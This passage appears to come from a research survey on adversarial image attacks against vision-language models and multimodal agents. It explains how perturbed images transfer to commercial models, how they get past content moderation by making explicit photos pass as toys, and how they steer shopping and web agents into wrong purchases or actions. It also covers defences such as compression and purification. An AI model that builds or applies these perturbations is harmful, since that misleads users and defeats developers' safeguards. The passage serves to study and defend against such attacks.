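Liu and Lao then asked every model in the corresponding set 15 harmless questions about each photo. They compared each reply with the same model's reply to the unaltered photo, giving 6,615 pairs. By a simple comparison of wording, 66.4% of the replies had changed markedly. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged that 46.6% had changed substantially in meaning.

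The same judge found the target phrase in only two replies. Another 17 contained something of the same kind, such as an account number in place of a card number, and 31 had a faint thematic trace. These 50 replies are 0.76% of the total. For each of the 50, about 88 replies had changed in wording and about 62 in meaning. Liu and Lao checked the judge against another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against people, so the borderline cases are uncertain, but the gap between the number of changed replies and the number with any trace of the target is far too large for that to matter.

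The overall rates combine very different models. BLIP-2 gave undisturbed answers in all 2,205 of its pairs, while each of the other three changed its wording in at least 98% of cases. Even without BLIP-2, only 1.1% of replies contain any trace of the target. BLIP-2's changing share of the surrogate set is also enough to explain the study's reported rise in disturbed replies, from 50% to 75%, as the sets grew larger. BLIP-2 made up half of the smallest set and a quarter of the largest, and the researchers tested each photo only on the models in its own set.

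| Picture | Replies with any trace of the target, out of 945 |
|---|---|
| Scanned shipping bill | 13 |
| Screenshot of a code editor | 11 |
| Photo of a dog | 8 |
| Collage of photos of a person | 8 |
| Screenshot of a web page | 5 |
| Photo of a cat | 5 |
| Screenshot of a chat | 0 |

Qwen2.5-VL produced the exact phrase, with the attacker's web address, when asked to extract the text from the code screenshot. Given the shipping bill, DeepSeek-VL described bank details instead of asking for a card number. Liu and Lao conclude that documents and screenshots carry injections best, because a normal description of them already contains similar content. The clearest cases fit this conclusion, but the full counts do not. The four documents and screenshots produced 29 traces and the three photographic images produced 21, or about seven per image in each group.

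The study does not cleanly test transfer, because the models that answered the questions had also supplied the gradients. Liu and Lao suspect that much of the loss occurs when AnyAttack converts the universal image, since the conversion tends to keep the general meaning and drop the exact words. They did not show BLIP-2 the universal image directly, which could have confirmed this. If they are right, the finding also matters for attacks on closed models, because attackers often use CLIP encoders as surrogates, and an encoder's summary of a picture may retain little of an exact string.

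Liu and Lao tested one image on GPT-4o, which was outside the surrogate sets. When they uploaded the code screenshot that had produced the web address, GPT-4o described visible distortion, read the code correctly and did not output the address. They ran this test once, by hand, and did not keep the transcript.

### The length of the output

Exact outputs may also transfer poorly because there are so many possible ones. A string of L tokens from a vocabulary of N can take N^L values, while a classifier with K labels has only K possible outputs. Chen and colleagues suggest this as a reason perturbations transfer between classifiers but not when the goal is a particular string.

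Suppose a perturbation made using one classifier pushes a second classifier with four labels to a random wrong answer. That answer will be the attacker's chosen label one time in three. A language model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of four has 4³ = 64 possible outputs, so a random wrong output matches the attacker's target only one time in 63. If the model writes ten tokens, it has over a million possible outputs.

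Real attacks don't push models at random, but the chance of a wrong token still grows with the length of the output. Suppose an image transfers well enough that the target model chooses each correct token 80% of the time, given the correct tokens before it. The image would then produce a one-token answer 80% of the time, but a 30-token tool call only about 0.1% of the time. A researcher who made 100 attempts at the tool call would probably see no successes and conclude that the image had no effect. This could partly explain why gradient-based images made on other models never succeeded in Chen and colleagues' own tests. It would also fit the earlier experiment by Aichberger and colleagues, in which a screen patch made the harmful program slightly more probable on a model it wasn't optimised on, but did not transfer effectively.

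Chen and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis. Counting the possible outputs cannot prove it, because the format of a tool call largely determines many of its tokens. If only five of the 30 tokens are uncertain, the success rate in the example rises from 0.1% to 33%.

Length cannot be the whole explanation. The jailbreaks in the 2024 study failed to transfer even though many different replies would have counted as successes. Conversely, Fu, Li and colleagues got long, correctly formatted web addresses from LeChat with text they had optimised on a related open model. A direct test would keep the surrogate and target models the same, vary only the length of the required string, and record the probability of each token. If the hypothesis is right, the success rate should fall steadily as the string gets longer.

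Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested that the cause was instead the enormous number of possible images. Their images contained 786,432 brightness values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^1,900,000 images, whereas a text suffix of 20 tokens has only about 10^100 possible versions. With so many images available, the optimisation can easily find one that exploits peculiarities of the surrogate, which would explain why eight models were as quick to attack as one. But attacks on image classifiers do transfer, even though those attackers also have a vast number of images to choose from.

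The explanations are compatible, and they suggest different ways for an attacker to improve transfer. An attacker could address mismatched representations by using a surrogate closer to the target model, excessive freedom by constraining the image more tightly, and long outputs by choosing a shorter target string.

### Text that fails between model families

If a shared input were enough for transfer, optimised text should work on many models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested this with tool-using agents in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging systems. They placed 15 optimised tokens before and 15 after a plain statement of the attacker's goal, inside content the agent would read during its task. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the action, such as sending an email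 or transferring money.

The researchers optimised the text injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They then tried only those that had worked there at least once, unchanged, on other models. Some were written for a single task, and others were meant to work across many.

| Target model | Injections for a single task | Injections for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used for the optimisation | 61.3% | 47.5% |
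| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Text therefore transferred to much larger models in the same family, whereas the image jailbreaks of 2024 lost most of their effect when the same model was trained for longer. The two results measure different things, but the contrast fits Gupta and colleagues' explanation. The near-total failure on GPT-5 and Claude shows the limits of that explanation. A shared input makes transfer possible, but the other model must also respond to the text in a similar way. The Prismatic models to which text had transferred well were small, and many had the same language model.

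The length of the output probably doesn't explain this failure. Hofer and colleagues optimised for a sentence in which the agent agrees to carry out the action, and left the agent to write the tool call. They didn't optimise for an exact call because a single wrong character can break one.

The optimisation method may have been part of the problem. In a test on two of the four simulated systems, replacing tokens at random worked at least as well as following the gradients, with success rates of about 33% and 25%. GPT-5 was also hard to attack by any method. When the researchers had a language model write and revise injections using GPT-5's own responses, the best version succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs. A developer who tested GPT-5 only with text prepared on Qwen would therefore have missed most of the risk.

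## Images that change what another model sees

Perturbed images transfer to closed commercial models when the attacker only wants to change what the model sees. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three open CLIP encoders to alter a picture of a butterfly. A person would still see the butterfly, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other models shown in the paper described someone in bed with cats.

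Whether an attack transfers depends more on what the attacker optimises than on how broad the goal is. Breadth can't be the whole explanation, since the image jailbreaks that failed to transfer in 2024 also had a broad goal.

### Borrowing the meaning of another picture

A CLIP encoder learns from pictures paired with captions. Training moves the vector for each picture towards the vector for its own caption and away from those for other captions, so pictures with similar content end up with similar vectors. To pass a butterfly off as a bedroom, the attacker takes a real photograph of a bedroom, the reference picture r, and solves

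maximise over δ: the average of cos( f(x + δ), f(r) ) over all surrogates f, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, f is an encoder, and cos is cosine similarity. The formula contains neither the user's question nor a desired reply, and the attacker doesn't need a language model. Some methods replace the reference picture with a caption, or use both.

The argument about rotated representations, which explained why other attacks fail, also shows why this one can succeed. Suppose the target model's encoder holds the same information as the surrogate in rotated form, so that f̃(x) = Qf(x) for every picture. The attacker doesn't know Q. But if the perturbation makes f(x + δ) equal to f(r), then

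f̃(x + δ) = Qf(x + δ) = Qf(r) = f̃(r)

The second encoder also represents the altered butterfly as the bedroom. The rest of the target model receives the same numbers as for an ordinary photograph of a bedroom, which its developers trained it to describe correctly. To cause a specific tool call, however, an image has to give the language model a representation that ordinary pictures don't produce. Training does little to make two language models respond to such an input in the same way.

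Two real encoders may match on ordinary photographs but differ on altered ones, so an attacker can easily find a perturbation that makes only the surrogate see the butterfly as a bedroom. Much of the progress since 2025 has come from steering the optimisation towards features that other models also recognise.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, give an example in which people can see such features. They optimised random noise to match the caption "Elon Musk is smoking". The result contained a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette and legible fragments of the caption. When they asked Grok 4.2 to generate a new image based on it, Grok produced a realistic picture of Musk smoking. They conclude that these perturbations encode concepts more than the quirks of one model, and expect them to work on any model whose image representations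 are close enough to CLIP's. This is one example, and the optimisation had more freedom than an attacker usually has because it didn't need to preserve an original photograph.

### What crops and several surrogates add

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, first looked at why earlier attacks of this kind failed on commercial models. The failed perturbations were spread almost evenly over the picture and had little recognisable detail. The models often detected something but couldn't interpret it. In 76% of one earlier method's failures on Gemini 2.0, the model gave a vague description, such as "blurry" or "abstract".

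M-Attack crops the altered picture at random at every step, enlarges the crop to full size, and moves it towards the reference picture. A perturbation that depends on one exact arrangement of pixels stops working when the crop shifts, so the optimisation favours shapes that remain recognisable in many overlapping regions.

Without cropping, the altered pictures matched the reference picture most closely on the surrogate models but had the lowest success rate on the commercial models. An attacker who keeps the picture with the best surrogate score may therefore keep one that transfers poorly. Randomly rotating or shifting the picture worked reasonably well in place of cropping, but changing its colours did not.

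M-Attack also averages the similarity over three CLIP encoders, which divide a picture into patches of different sizes. Encoders with small patches contribute fine detail, and those with large patches preserve the overall structure. Using a single encoder reduced success by about 40%.

The encoder that mattered most varied by target model. Removing the encoder with the smallest patches cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 66% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 39% on Gemini 2.0. Removing the one with the largest patches hardly affected GPT-4o but cut success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 26% to 3%. An attacker who knows nothing about the target's encoder therefore benefits from using a varied set of encoders.

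In the paper's main comparison, on 100 pictures with a limit of 16/255, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest earlier method in the comparison reached 42%, 48% and 23%.

### From 36% to 77% with the same surrogates

Nie and colleagues published O-Attack in September 2026. They compared it with M-Attack using the same three encoders, the same limit of 16/255 and the same number of optimisation steps. They also compared it with M-Attack-V2, a 2026 successor that uses a fourth encoder.

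| Target model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
| Average of ten frontier models | 36.2% | 65.5% | 77.1% |
| Average of 14 other models | 49.1% | 69.6% | 81.7% |

O-Attack more than doubled M-Attack's average on the frontier models, but M-Attack-V2 had already achieved most of that gain. Among the three named models, O-Attack improved most over M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4. Success still varied across all 24 models and was lowest, at 49%, on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite. The "frontier" average covers some of the companies' smaller models, such as Flash-Lite, as well as their most capable ones.

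M-Attack's rates in this table are much lower than the original ones, partly because Nie and colleagues required the model's captions of the altered and reference pictures to be more alike. When Li and colleagues applied the same stricter threshold to 1,000 pictures, M-Attack succeeded on 61% with GPT-4o and under 6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nie and colleagues later measured rates of 29% on GPT-5.4 and 43% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two tests differed, but they suggest that newer models do not automatically resist an old attack.

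O-Attack keeps the crops and multiple surrogates, and adds three things. First, it uses intermediate layers. An encoder processes a picture through a series of layers, and earlier attacks matched only the output of the last one. Nie and colleagues wanted to know whether other layers also hold meaning that different models share.

They measured this with CKA, the same similarity measure that had said little about whether soft prompts would transfer. To compare two layers, they passed the same 1,000 captioned pictures through both. If the rows of X and Y hold the two layers' vectors for those pictures, with the average vector subtracted, then

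CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent way to calculate it is to make a table for each layer showing how closely every pair of pictures aligns, and then take the cosine similarity of the two tables. If both layers place two beach photographs close together and a bus far away, the tables are similar and CKA is high. The vectors in the two layers can have different lengths.

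CKA ignores rotations of the representation space. This attack makes one image's representation match another's, which still works after such a rotation, as shown above, so CKA suits it better than it suited soft prompts.

Nie and colleagues compared the last five layers of two CLIP encoders with those of two open vision-language models, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. Within an encoder, the layers nearest the output were very similar to one another, with CKA similarity above 0.9 in places. For one pair of surrogate and target models, some earlier layers matched better than the last. Pictures and captions also aligned at several late layers, sometimes at least as well as at the last one.

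O-Attack therefore matches the reference picture at several late layers at once and leaves out the early layers, where the encoder has not yet aligned pictures with captions. The analysis can't show that commercial models have the same structure, because outsiders cannot inspect their layers. Nie and colleagues also acknowledge that a high CKA does not by itself guarantee transfer.

The second addition is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during the optimisation, so the perturbation has to work on many slightly different versions of each encoder. The range of possible dropout widens as the optimisation proceeds, so that the image first acquires the right meaning and then has to keep it under more varied conditions.

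Third, O-Attack favours agreement by maximising the average similarity across surrogates and crops, minus a penalty for variance in that similarity. If one perturbation scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three surrogates and another scores 0.7 on each, their averages are equal, but the second ranks higher because it relies less on the peculiarities of any one encoder. O-Attack also pulls the image towards captions of the reference picture and away from captions of the original.

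Nie and colleagues tested versions of the attack with some of these parts removed on six commercial models.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| M-Attack | 39.7% |
| Agreement only | 59.8% |
| Agreement and captions | 60.7% |
| Agreement, captions and late layers | 71.2% |
| Agreement, late layers and dropout, without captions | 64.2% |
| Full O-Attack | 81.4% |

Adding late layers to agreement and captions raised success by about ten points. That supports the analysis, but it is only a quarter of the total gain over M-Attack. The largest gain came from a version that used no intermediate layers. Some of that gain may reflect extra computation, because O-Attack compares several crops at every step. Reducing the number of crops from ten to three lowered the full attack's success from 81.4% to 71.7%.

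Dropout's contribution is less certain. The chosen schedule added ten points, but three other schedules reached only 73% to 76%, little better than no dropout. Nie and colleagues compared the schedules on the same six commercial models they used for the reported result, so they may have picked one that happened to suit those models. The rates for the partial versions are whole percentages on each model, which suggests they were tested on about 100 pictures, so differences of a few points could be chance.

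The number of surrogate encoders had a clearer effect. Success rose from 60.0% with one encoder to 81.4% with three, and a fourth raised it only to 82.2%. Even with one encoder, O-Attack did better than M-Attack with three. Preparing an image with three encoders took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card.

The size of the perturbation still matters. At a limit of 8/255, O-Attack's average on the six models was 47.7%, compared with 12.2% for M-Attack. Parts of the original picture can also remain in the models' descriptions. When Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field, several models described sheep inside a vehicle, some with the boat's Yamaha logo on it, and a few called the scene surreal.

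The attack changes the picture's apparent content, so it doesn't have to anticipate the user's question. On a set of questions about pictures, the average accuracy of the six models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. This drop includes all wrong answers, not just those that matched the reference picture. Nie and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether pictures contained unsafe content. GPT-5.5's average detection rate fell from 76.3% on the original pictures to 9.1% on the altered ones, and Claude's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

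### Honest answers about the wrong picture

Zhang and colleagues avoided new methods to find out how little an attacker needs. They ran ordinary projected gradient descent on several public CLIP encoders, an approach that dates from 2016, randomly changing the image during the optimisation. They limited the perturbation to 8/255 in most tests. They attacked six production models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6 Plus). Some tests used related image generators.

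One experiment used photographs of ten public figures, each altered to resemble each of the other nine, for a total of 90 images. Grok named the attacker's chosen person 54% of the time, Qwen 49%, Llama 36% and Gemini 22%. The four models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, so hiding an identity is much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. The rate for the chosen person was near zero at a perturbation limit of 4/255 but between 56% and 78% at 16/255. The experiment left out GPT-5.4 and Claude because they generally refuse to identify people.

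Zhang and colleagues also tested content moderation. Three image generators had refused every request to make cartoon versions of ten explicit photographs. After the researchers altered the photographs to resemble dolls or teddy bears, the generators accepted between 70% and 100% of the requests, depending on the generator and the toy. The range of 22% to 100% in the paper's abstract therefore covers very different tasks, from making Gemini name a particular person to making an image generator accept a request.

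The cartoons still showed the explicit content of the original photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the part of the system that judges the request processed the image as a toy, while the part that draws used the visible picture. If so, a perturbation can mislead one component without misleading the others.

In a third experiment, the researchers altered eight photographs of historical events to match the words "fake news" and asked models whether the photographs were authentic. Claude called them fake in 37.5% of attempts, Grok in 97.5%, and a Gemini image model in 100%. These results are harder to interpret because the photographs really had been manipulated. In a separate test, three models were asked which of two pictures was manipulated and correctly identified the altered one from its visible noise, so the same noise may explain some of the answers counted as successes.

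Zhang and colleagues describe all of this as a failure of perception, not of alignment (the training that makes a model helpful, honest and unwilling to do harm). Five of the six models mistook a photograph of a drug that causes birth defects for one of a prenatal supplement, and said it was safe in pregnancy, in all five attempts. Only Gemini recognised the drug. The other models' answers were honest, but they had misidentified the drug. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help when it fails to recognise that what it sees is dangerous.

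A model's policies can still limit the harm, but not consistently. GPT-5.4 and Claude declined to name the person in a news report about an arrest, so altering the report to suggest Elon Musk had no effect on them. But when the report was about an actor's death, both models named Musk in every attempt, even though the text gave the actor's name.

To plan their attacks, Zhang and colleagues imagine a "perception oracle", an attacker with complete control over what the model sees. The oracle can show the user one picture and the model another, but the model still answers honestly. A perturbation that only changes perception cannot achieve anything the oracle cannot. For example, no picture would make a model with access to current news answer "who died today?" with the name of someone who is alive.

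These attacks changed models' descriptions, answers and judgements, but no test required an image to produce a tool call chosen by the attacker, so none of the results is by itself a tool hijack. The success rates of 77% and 100% are therefore consistent with the near-total failure of perturbed images to dictate exact outputs on other models. Whether a misread image leads to a harmful action depends on what the user has asked the assistant to do with it.

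This kind of attack also works less well on documents than on photographs. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a news article, the attack failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked, but not if the user asked what the article said about the person. On packaging with prominent text, the attack needed a limit of 32/255, four times the usual one, and the models often still mentioned the original text. A scanned invoice is mostly text, so an attacker would probably find it harder to change the total on the clerk's scan than to change the subject of a holiday photograph.

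### Compression, purification and robust training

A developer can try to remove any perturbation by processing each picture before the model receives it. JPEG compression discards much of the fine detail, while smoothing and resizing blend neighbouring pixels. Purification reconstructs the picture. *CoDefend* (2025) describes the best-known purification method, DiffPure, which adds a little random noise and then rebuilds the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. Ideally, the added noise obscures the perturbation and the rebuilt image keeps only the ordinary content.

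Several papers on new attacks also test such defences. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports results for six open and two commercial models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compares its IAU-FOA attack with two others on six commercial models, using a purification method called DISCO.

| Attack | Models | No defence | JPEG | Purification |
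|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Grounding-Driven Attack* | Six open, two commercial | 43.3% | 29.4% | 25.8% (DiffPure) |
| M-Attack-V2 | Six commercial | 63.8% | 55.7% | 29.7% (DISCO) |
| MPCAttack | Six commercial | 69.0% | 64.0% | 38.2% (DISCO) |
| IAU-FOA | Six commercial | 85.5% | 80.3% | 58.7% (DISCO) |

Purification was more effective than compression in every row, but it never stopped the attack. The strongest attack still succeeded more often after purification than the weakest did with no defence. Reducing the number of colours lowered the average in *Grounding-Driven Attack* only from 43.3% to 42.0%.

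In tests on four open models, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) found that compression had a larger effect, lowering M-Attack-V2's success rate from 77.6% to 58.2%. After DiffPure was applied, an older attack succeeded 16.9% of the time and the paper's own attack 42.7%.

Newer attacks probably survive image processing better because they put more of the perturbation into broad shapes and less into fine noise. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes an attack designed to do this. After compression, or after cropping and resizing, its success rate on three closed models was generally 9 to 16 percentage points higher than M-Attack-V2's. The features that help an image transfer may therefore also help it survive processing, since both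 depend on content that stays recognisable when details change.

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) tested perturbations made on the open model MiniGPT-4 and found that mild random resizing and padding gave only limited protection, while JPEG compression consistently weakened the attack. The limited effect of resizing fits the use of random crops in the optimisation, which prepares an image for small changes in size and position.

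These tests probably overstate the protection, because they appear to apply each defence only after the image is finished. An adaptive attacker would include the expected compression or purification in the optimisation, just as M-Attack includes crops. *Forbid Your Attention* (2026) instead adapted the defences to its attack, for instance by filtering the frequencies that the attack manipulates. That is a useful test of the attack, but it doesn't show how a defence would hold up against an attacker who knew about it. Nie and colleagues tested no defences, so it is unknown how well O-Attack survives them.

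Adaptive attacks have often beaten published defences. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers evaded ten methods for detecting altered images in 2017, then broke seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, and later broke all 13 in a group published between 2018 and 2020. They add that an attacker can try again. If a defence blocks 95% of altered images and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 images has a 64% chance that at least one works. The attacker needs a way to test images on the target model, such as a private account.

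Developers could instead make the encoder itself more robust by training it on perturbed images. This has held up better against adaptive attacks, but it takes a lot of computation and tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Summarizing earlier research, *Grounding-Driven Attack* notes that the gains of a robustly trained encoder often don't carry over fully to the vision-language model built on it. Other methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but according to Zhang and colleagues, it usually covers only changes even smaller than those people fail to notice.

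Zhang and colleagues suggest asking models to say what they see. Grok once recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes and praised their Air Jordan styling, a description that could have alerted the user to the attack. Checking the picture with an image search is less reliable, because the perturbation can mislead search engines too. Google's image search returned results about Elon Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump. A description helps only if someone compares it with the picture, and a user who lets an assistant work unattended may never do so.

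## From a false picture to a wrong action

An attacker can get an agent to take a chosen action by making it misread an image, if following the user's instructions would then lead it to take that action. The attacker doesn't have to make the model write a particular tool call, which rarely works on a model whose weights are secret.

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to add the best-rated red kettle to the basket. The results page lists three kettles.

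| Item | Colour in the photo | Rating in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 4.3 |
| 2 | Red | 4.6 |
| 3 | Black | 4.9 |

The correct call adds item 2. The seller of item 3 cannot change the ratings or the other listings, but can upload a perturbed photo that makes the agent see a red kettle. The agent then reads and compares all three ratings correctly and adds item 3. The seller doesn't need to know the function's name, the format of the call or the item's position on the page, because the agent works these out itself.

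The trick would have failed if item 3 had a rating of 4.1. More generally, let q be the user's request, t the text on the page, s what the model sees in the picture, and π(q, t, s) the action the agent then takes. An attacker who controls only s can obtain only the actions in the set

{ π(q, t, s) : s is the content of some picture }

This applies Zhang and colleagues' "perception oracle" to tools. For the kettle request, the set includes adding item 3 but not emailing the user's contacts to the seller, because no picture of a kettle would lead the agent to do that.

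The attack works only if the model misreads the image and the agent then acts on that misreading, despite any text on the page that contradicts it.

### One altered image on a web page

In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*, Wu, Koh and colleagues (2024) tested this route on 200 tasks in VisualWebArena, a set of simulated websites with classified ads, a forum and a shop. Each task paired a user's request with a conflicting goal for the attacker. They altered one image per task, changing each pixel value by at most 16/256 of its range, and started the agent on the page that contained the image. Most of the pages had more than ten images.

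The best agent could complete only 17% of the original benchmark, so the researchers used only tasks it could do. Otherwise, an agent that couldn't use the website might have seemed to resist an attack.

Some of the attacker's goals required only that the agent form a false belief, for example about colour, price or the number of objects, which Wu and colleagues call "illusioning". Others required the agent to pursue an unrelated aim, such as posting a comment when the user had asked it to find a product, which they call "goal misdirection".

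The agents received a screenshot with numbered labels and a text list of the page's elements. Small pictures on a crowded page are hard to make out, so some developers add a captioner, a separate model that describes each picture in a sentence. Wu and colleagues used LLaVA, whose weights are public. Their captioner attack perturbs a picture so that LLaVA produces a caption the attacker chose, which the commercial model then receives as part of its text input.

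The CLIP attack uses four CLIP encoders as surrogates and needs no captioner. It changes the image so that the encoders match it more closely to a description of the false content and less closely to a description of the real content. During the optimisation, the researchers had vision-language models describe successive versions of each image, and kept the version whose description came closest to the goal. An attacker relying only on surrogates could not select images this way, so the results may overstate how well the attack transfers from surrogates alone.

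| Model behind the agent | Captioner attack, false belief | Captioner attack, unrelated goal | CLIP attack, no captions | CLIP attack, model writes its own captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% | 57% | 21% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 28% | 12% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 45% | 18% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 11% | 18% | 34% |

Both CLIP columns cover only false beliefs. After an attack worked once, the researchers tried the same image with a different request on the same page. The CLIP attack worked again in 56% to 70% of cases and the captioner attack in 67% to 87%. A seller could therefore affect many customers with one photo.

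These models are now old, but the first step of the attack still works. O-Attack changed the way much newer models interpreted images in most of its tests, though those tests did not involve agents.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues published a revised version, *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, which reports a success rate of up to 67% from altering a single image that covers less than 5% of the page. This figure appears to refer to the captioner attack on the GPT-4V agent, where the attacker has full access to the captioner, so it does not show that a perturbation transferred to GPT-4V itself.

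The 67% figure is probably an average over both kinds of goal. Rates of 75% and 57% average to 67% if about 55% of the tasks involved a false belief. With the same proportions, GPT-4o's 48% and 11% average to 31%, the rate in the revised version. For the CLIP attack on GPT-4o, that version gives 19% when the model writes its own captions and 10% when it has none. Both rates match the same calculation if the CLIP attack never achieved an unrelated goal.

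### Tracing the attack through the agent

The revised version represents an agent as a graph of components that pass their outputs to one another, and traces the attacker's influence along the connections. In an agent with a captioner, an altered picture can influence the commercial model through either the screenshot or the caption.

To find out which connection mattered, the researchers showed GPT-4V the pictures that had fooled LLaVA. GPT-4V described them accurately 95% of the time and never produced the attacker's caption, yet the agent usually acted on the false captions. The perturbation had not transferred to GPT-4V, which is consistent with the general failure of adversarial images to make another model produce exact text. The attacker's text reached GPT-4V because the developer had connected GPT-4V to a model the attacker could control.

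Wu and colleagues then removed LLaVA and had each commercial model caption the pictures itself. The captioner attack's success at creating false beliefs fell from 75% to 5% on GPT-4V, while the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell only from 82% to 77%. This setup requires an extra call to the commercial model for every picture on the page.

However, having the model write its own captions made the CLIP attack more effective, raising its success rate on GPT-4V from 21% to 43%. A model that captions a picture sees it in isolation, whereas in a screenshot the picture is small and nearby text may reveal what it really shows. The researchers tested the effects of size and text by placing four pictures on an otherwise blank page. The attack succeeded 13% of the time when the altered picture was small relative to the screenshot and accompanied by text about the original, and 55% of the time when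 the picture was larger and had no such text.

A rough calculation suggests that the agent acts on a false caption about as reliably as on a true one. GPT-4V's captions matched the attacker's description for 58% of the altered images, and the agent completed 77% of ordinary tasks with its own captions. If false captions were as effective as true ones, the attack should succeed about 0.58 × 0.77 = 45% of the time, close to the measured 43%. For this agent, the attacker's main difficulty was therefore getting the model to misperceive the image.

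An attacker can also use the captioner to trigger actions unrelated to the picture, by making LLaVA's caption include a command, such as an order to leave a comment before doing anything else. The attack is then an ordinary prompt injection in text. GPT-4o followed such commands far less often than it accepted false descriptions. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI had trained it to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. That training offers less protection against a false description, because a description contains no instructions.

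The researchers recommend checking components against one another. Comparing LLaVA's caption with GPT-4V's would have exposed the captioner attack. This check would be less useful against the CLIP attack, which can mislead several models in the same way.

### When the picture contradicts the price

In the kettle example, nothing on the page contradicted the altered photo. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tested a harder case, where the page's text gives the right answer. They built 200 shopping scenarios modelled on Amazon, eBay and Taobao. Each contained a cheap item at $10 to $50 and an expensive one at $200 to $2,000, with the prices visible. The user asked for the cheaper item, and the attack succeeded if the agent selected the expensive one.

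Their attack, PriceBlind, perturbs the expensive item's photo by at most 8/255 and minimises

L_action + λ · L_dec

L_action is the negative log-probability of a click on the expensive item. L_dec moves the photo's representation away from its original value and towards the average representation of 500 cheap products, such as plastic containers and notebooks. The weight λ sets the balance between the two losses.

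PriceBlind optimises an image both to make an expensive item look cheap and to make the agent click on it. On one agent, optimising only for the click succeeded 45% of the time and optimising only for the cheap appearance succeeded 39% of the time, while optimising for both succeeded 82% of the time. A second agent selected the expensive item 79% of the time. With unaltered photos, both agents selected it only 4% of the time. The agents ran on Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6, the models that supplied the gradients, so these are white-box results.

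The rates were 41% for GPT-4o, 39% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which were used in the optimisation. Qian and Kang acknowledge in an appendix that this test was much simpler than using an agent. The model received one screenshot and one instruction, and returned only the coordinates of a click. It could not then open the product page, check the price or correct its choice, so the rates do not estimate how often a deployed agent would buy the item.

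The attacker also knew more than a real seller would. Computing L_action requires a screenshot of the page or reliable knowledge of where the product will appear, and a seller who uploads a photo cannot control which products surround it.

With so few items to choose from, a model that ignored the prices and chose at random would select the expensive one half the time. The models chose it only 2% of the time with the unaltered photo and 35% to 41% of the time with the perturbed photo, so the perturbation clearly affected them. But the higher rates don't establish that the models identified the item as cheap, because the models may only have stopped using the price.

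Qian and Kang inspected the agents' explanations in successful attacks, which suggest three kinds of error. In 45% of these attacks, the agent acknowledged the price but still described the item as good value. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it attributed a neighbouring item's price to the target. The researchers caution that an agent's explanation may be a rationalisation rather than the cause of its choice.

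The attack also succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. In a supplementary test, it worked about 68% of the time when the user set a strict limit of $50, 91% when the user wanted something "budget-friendly", and 95% when the user asked for the best deal as soon as possible. A vague request leaves the agent to judge what counts as a bargain, and the photo can influence that judgement.

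Agents can often get the price without the screenshot. When Qian and Kang gave the agent the page's underlying structure as well as the screenshot, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 52%. With the structure alone, it fell to 13%. A defence that verifies the user's constraint separately before the agent acts reduced the success rate to 12%, compared with 53% to 58% for encoders trained to resist perturbations, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered pages from 96% to 88%.

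This kind of check suits prices because ordinary code can compare two numbers. It would not protect the user who wants a red kettle if the colour appears only in the photo.

### False entries in an agent's memory

A misread image can also affect requests the user makes later. Some assistants keep a long-term memory of past conversations, including pictures. When the user asks a new question, the system retrieves the entries most similar to it and adds them to the model's input. The model then treats a stored picture, or a description of it, as a record of something that happened.

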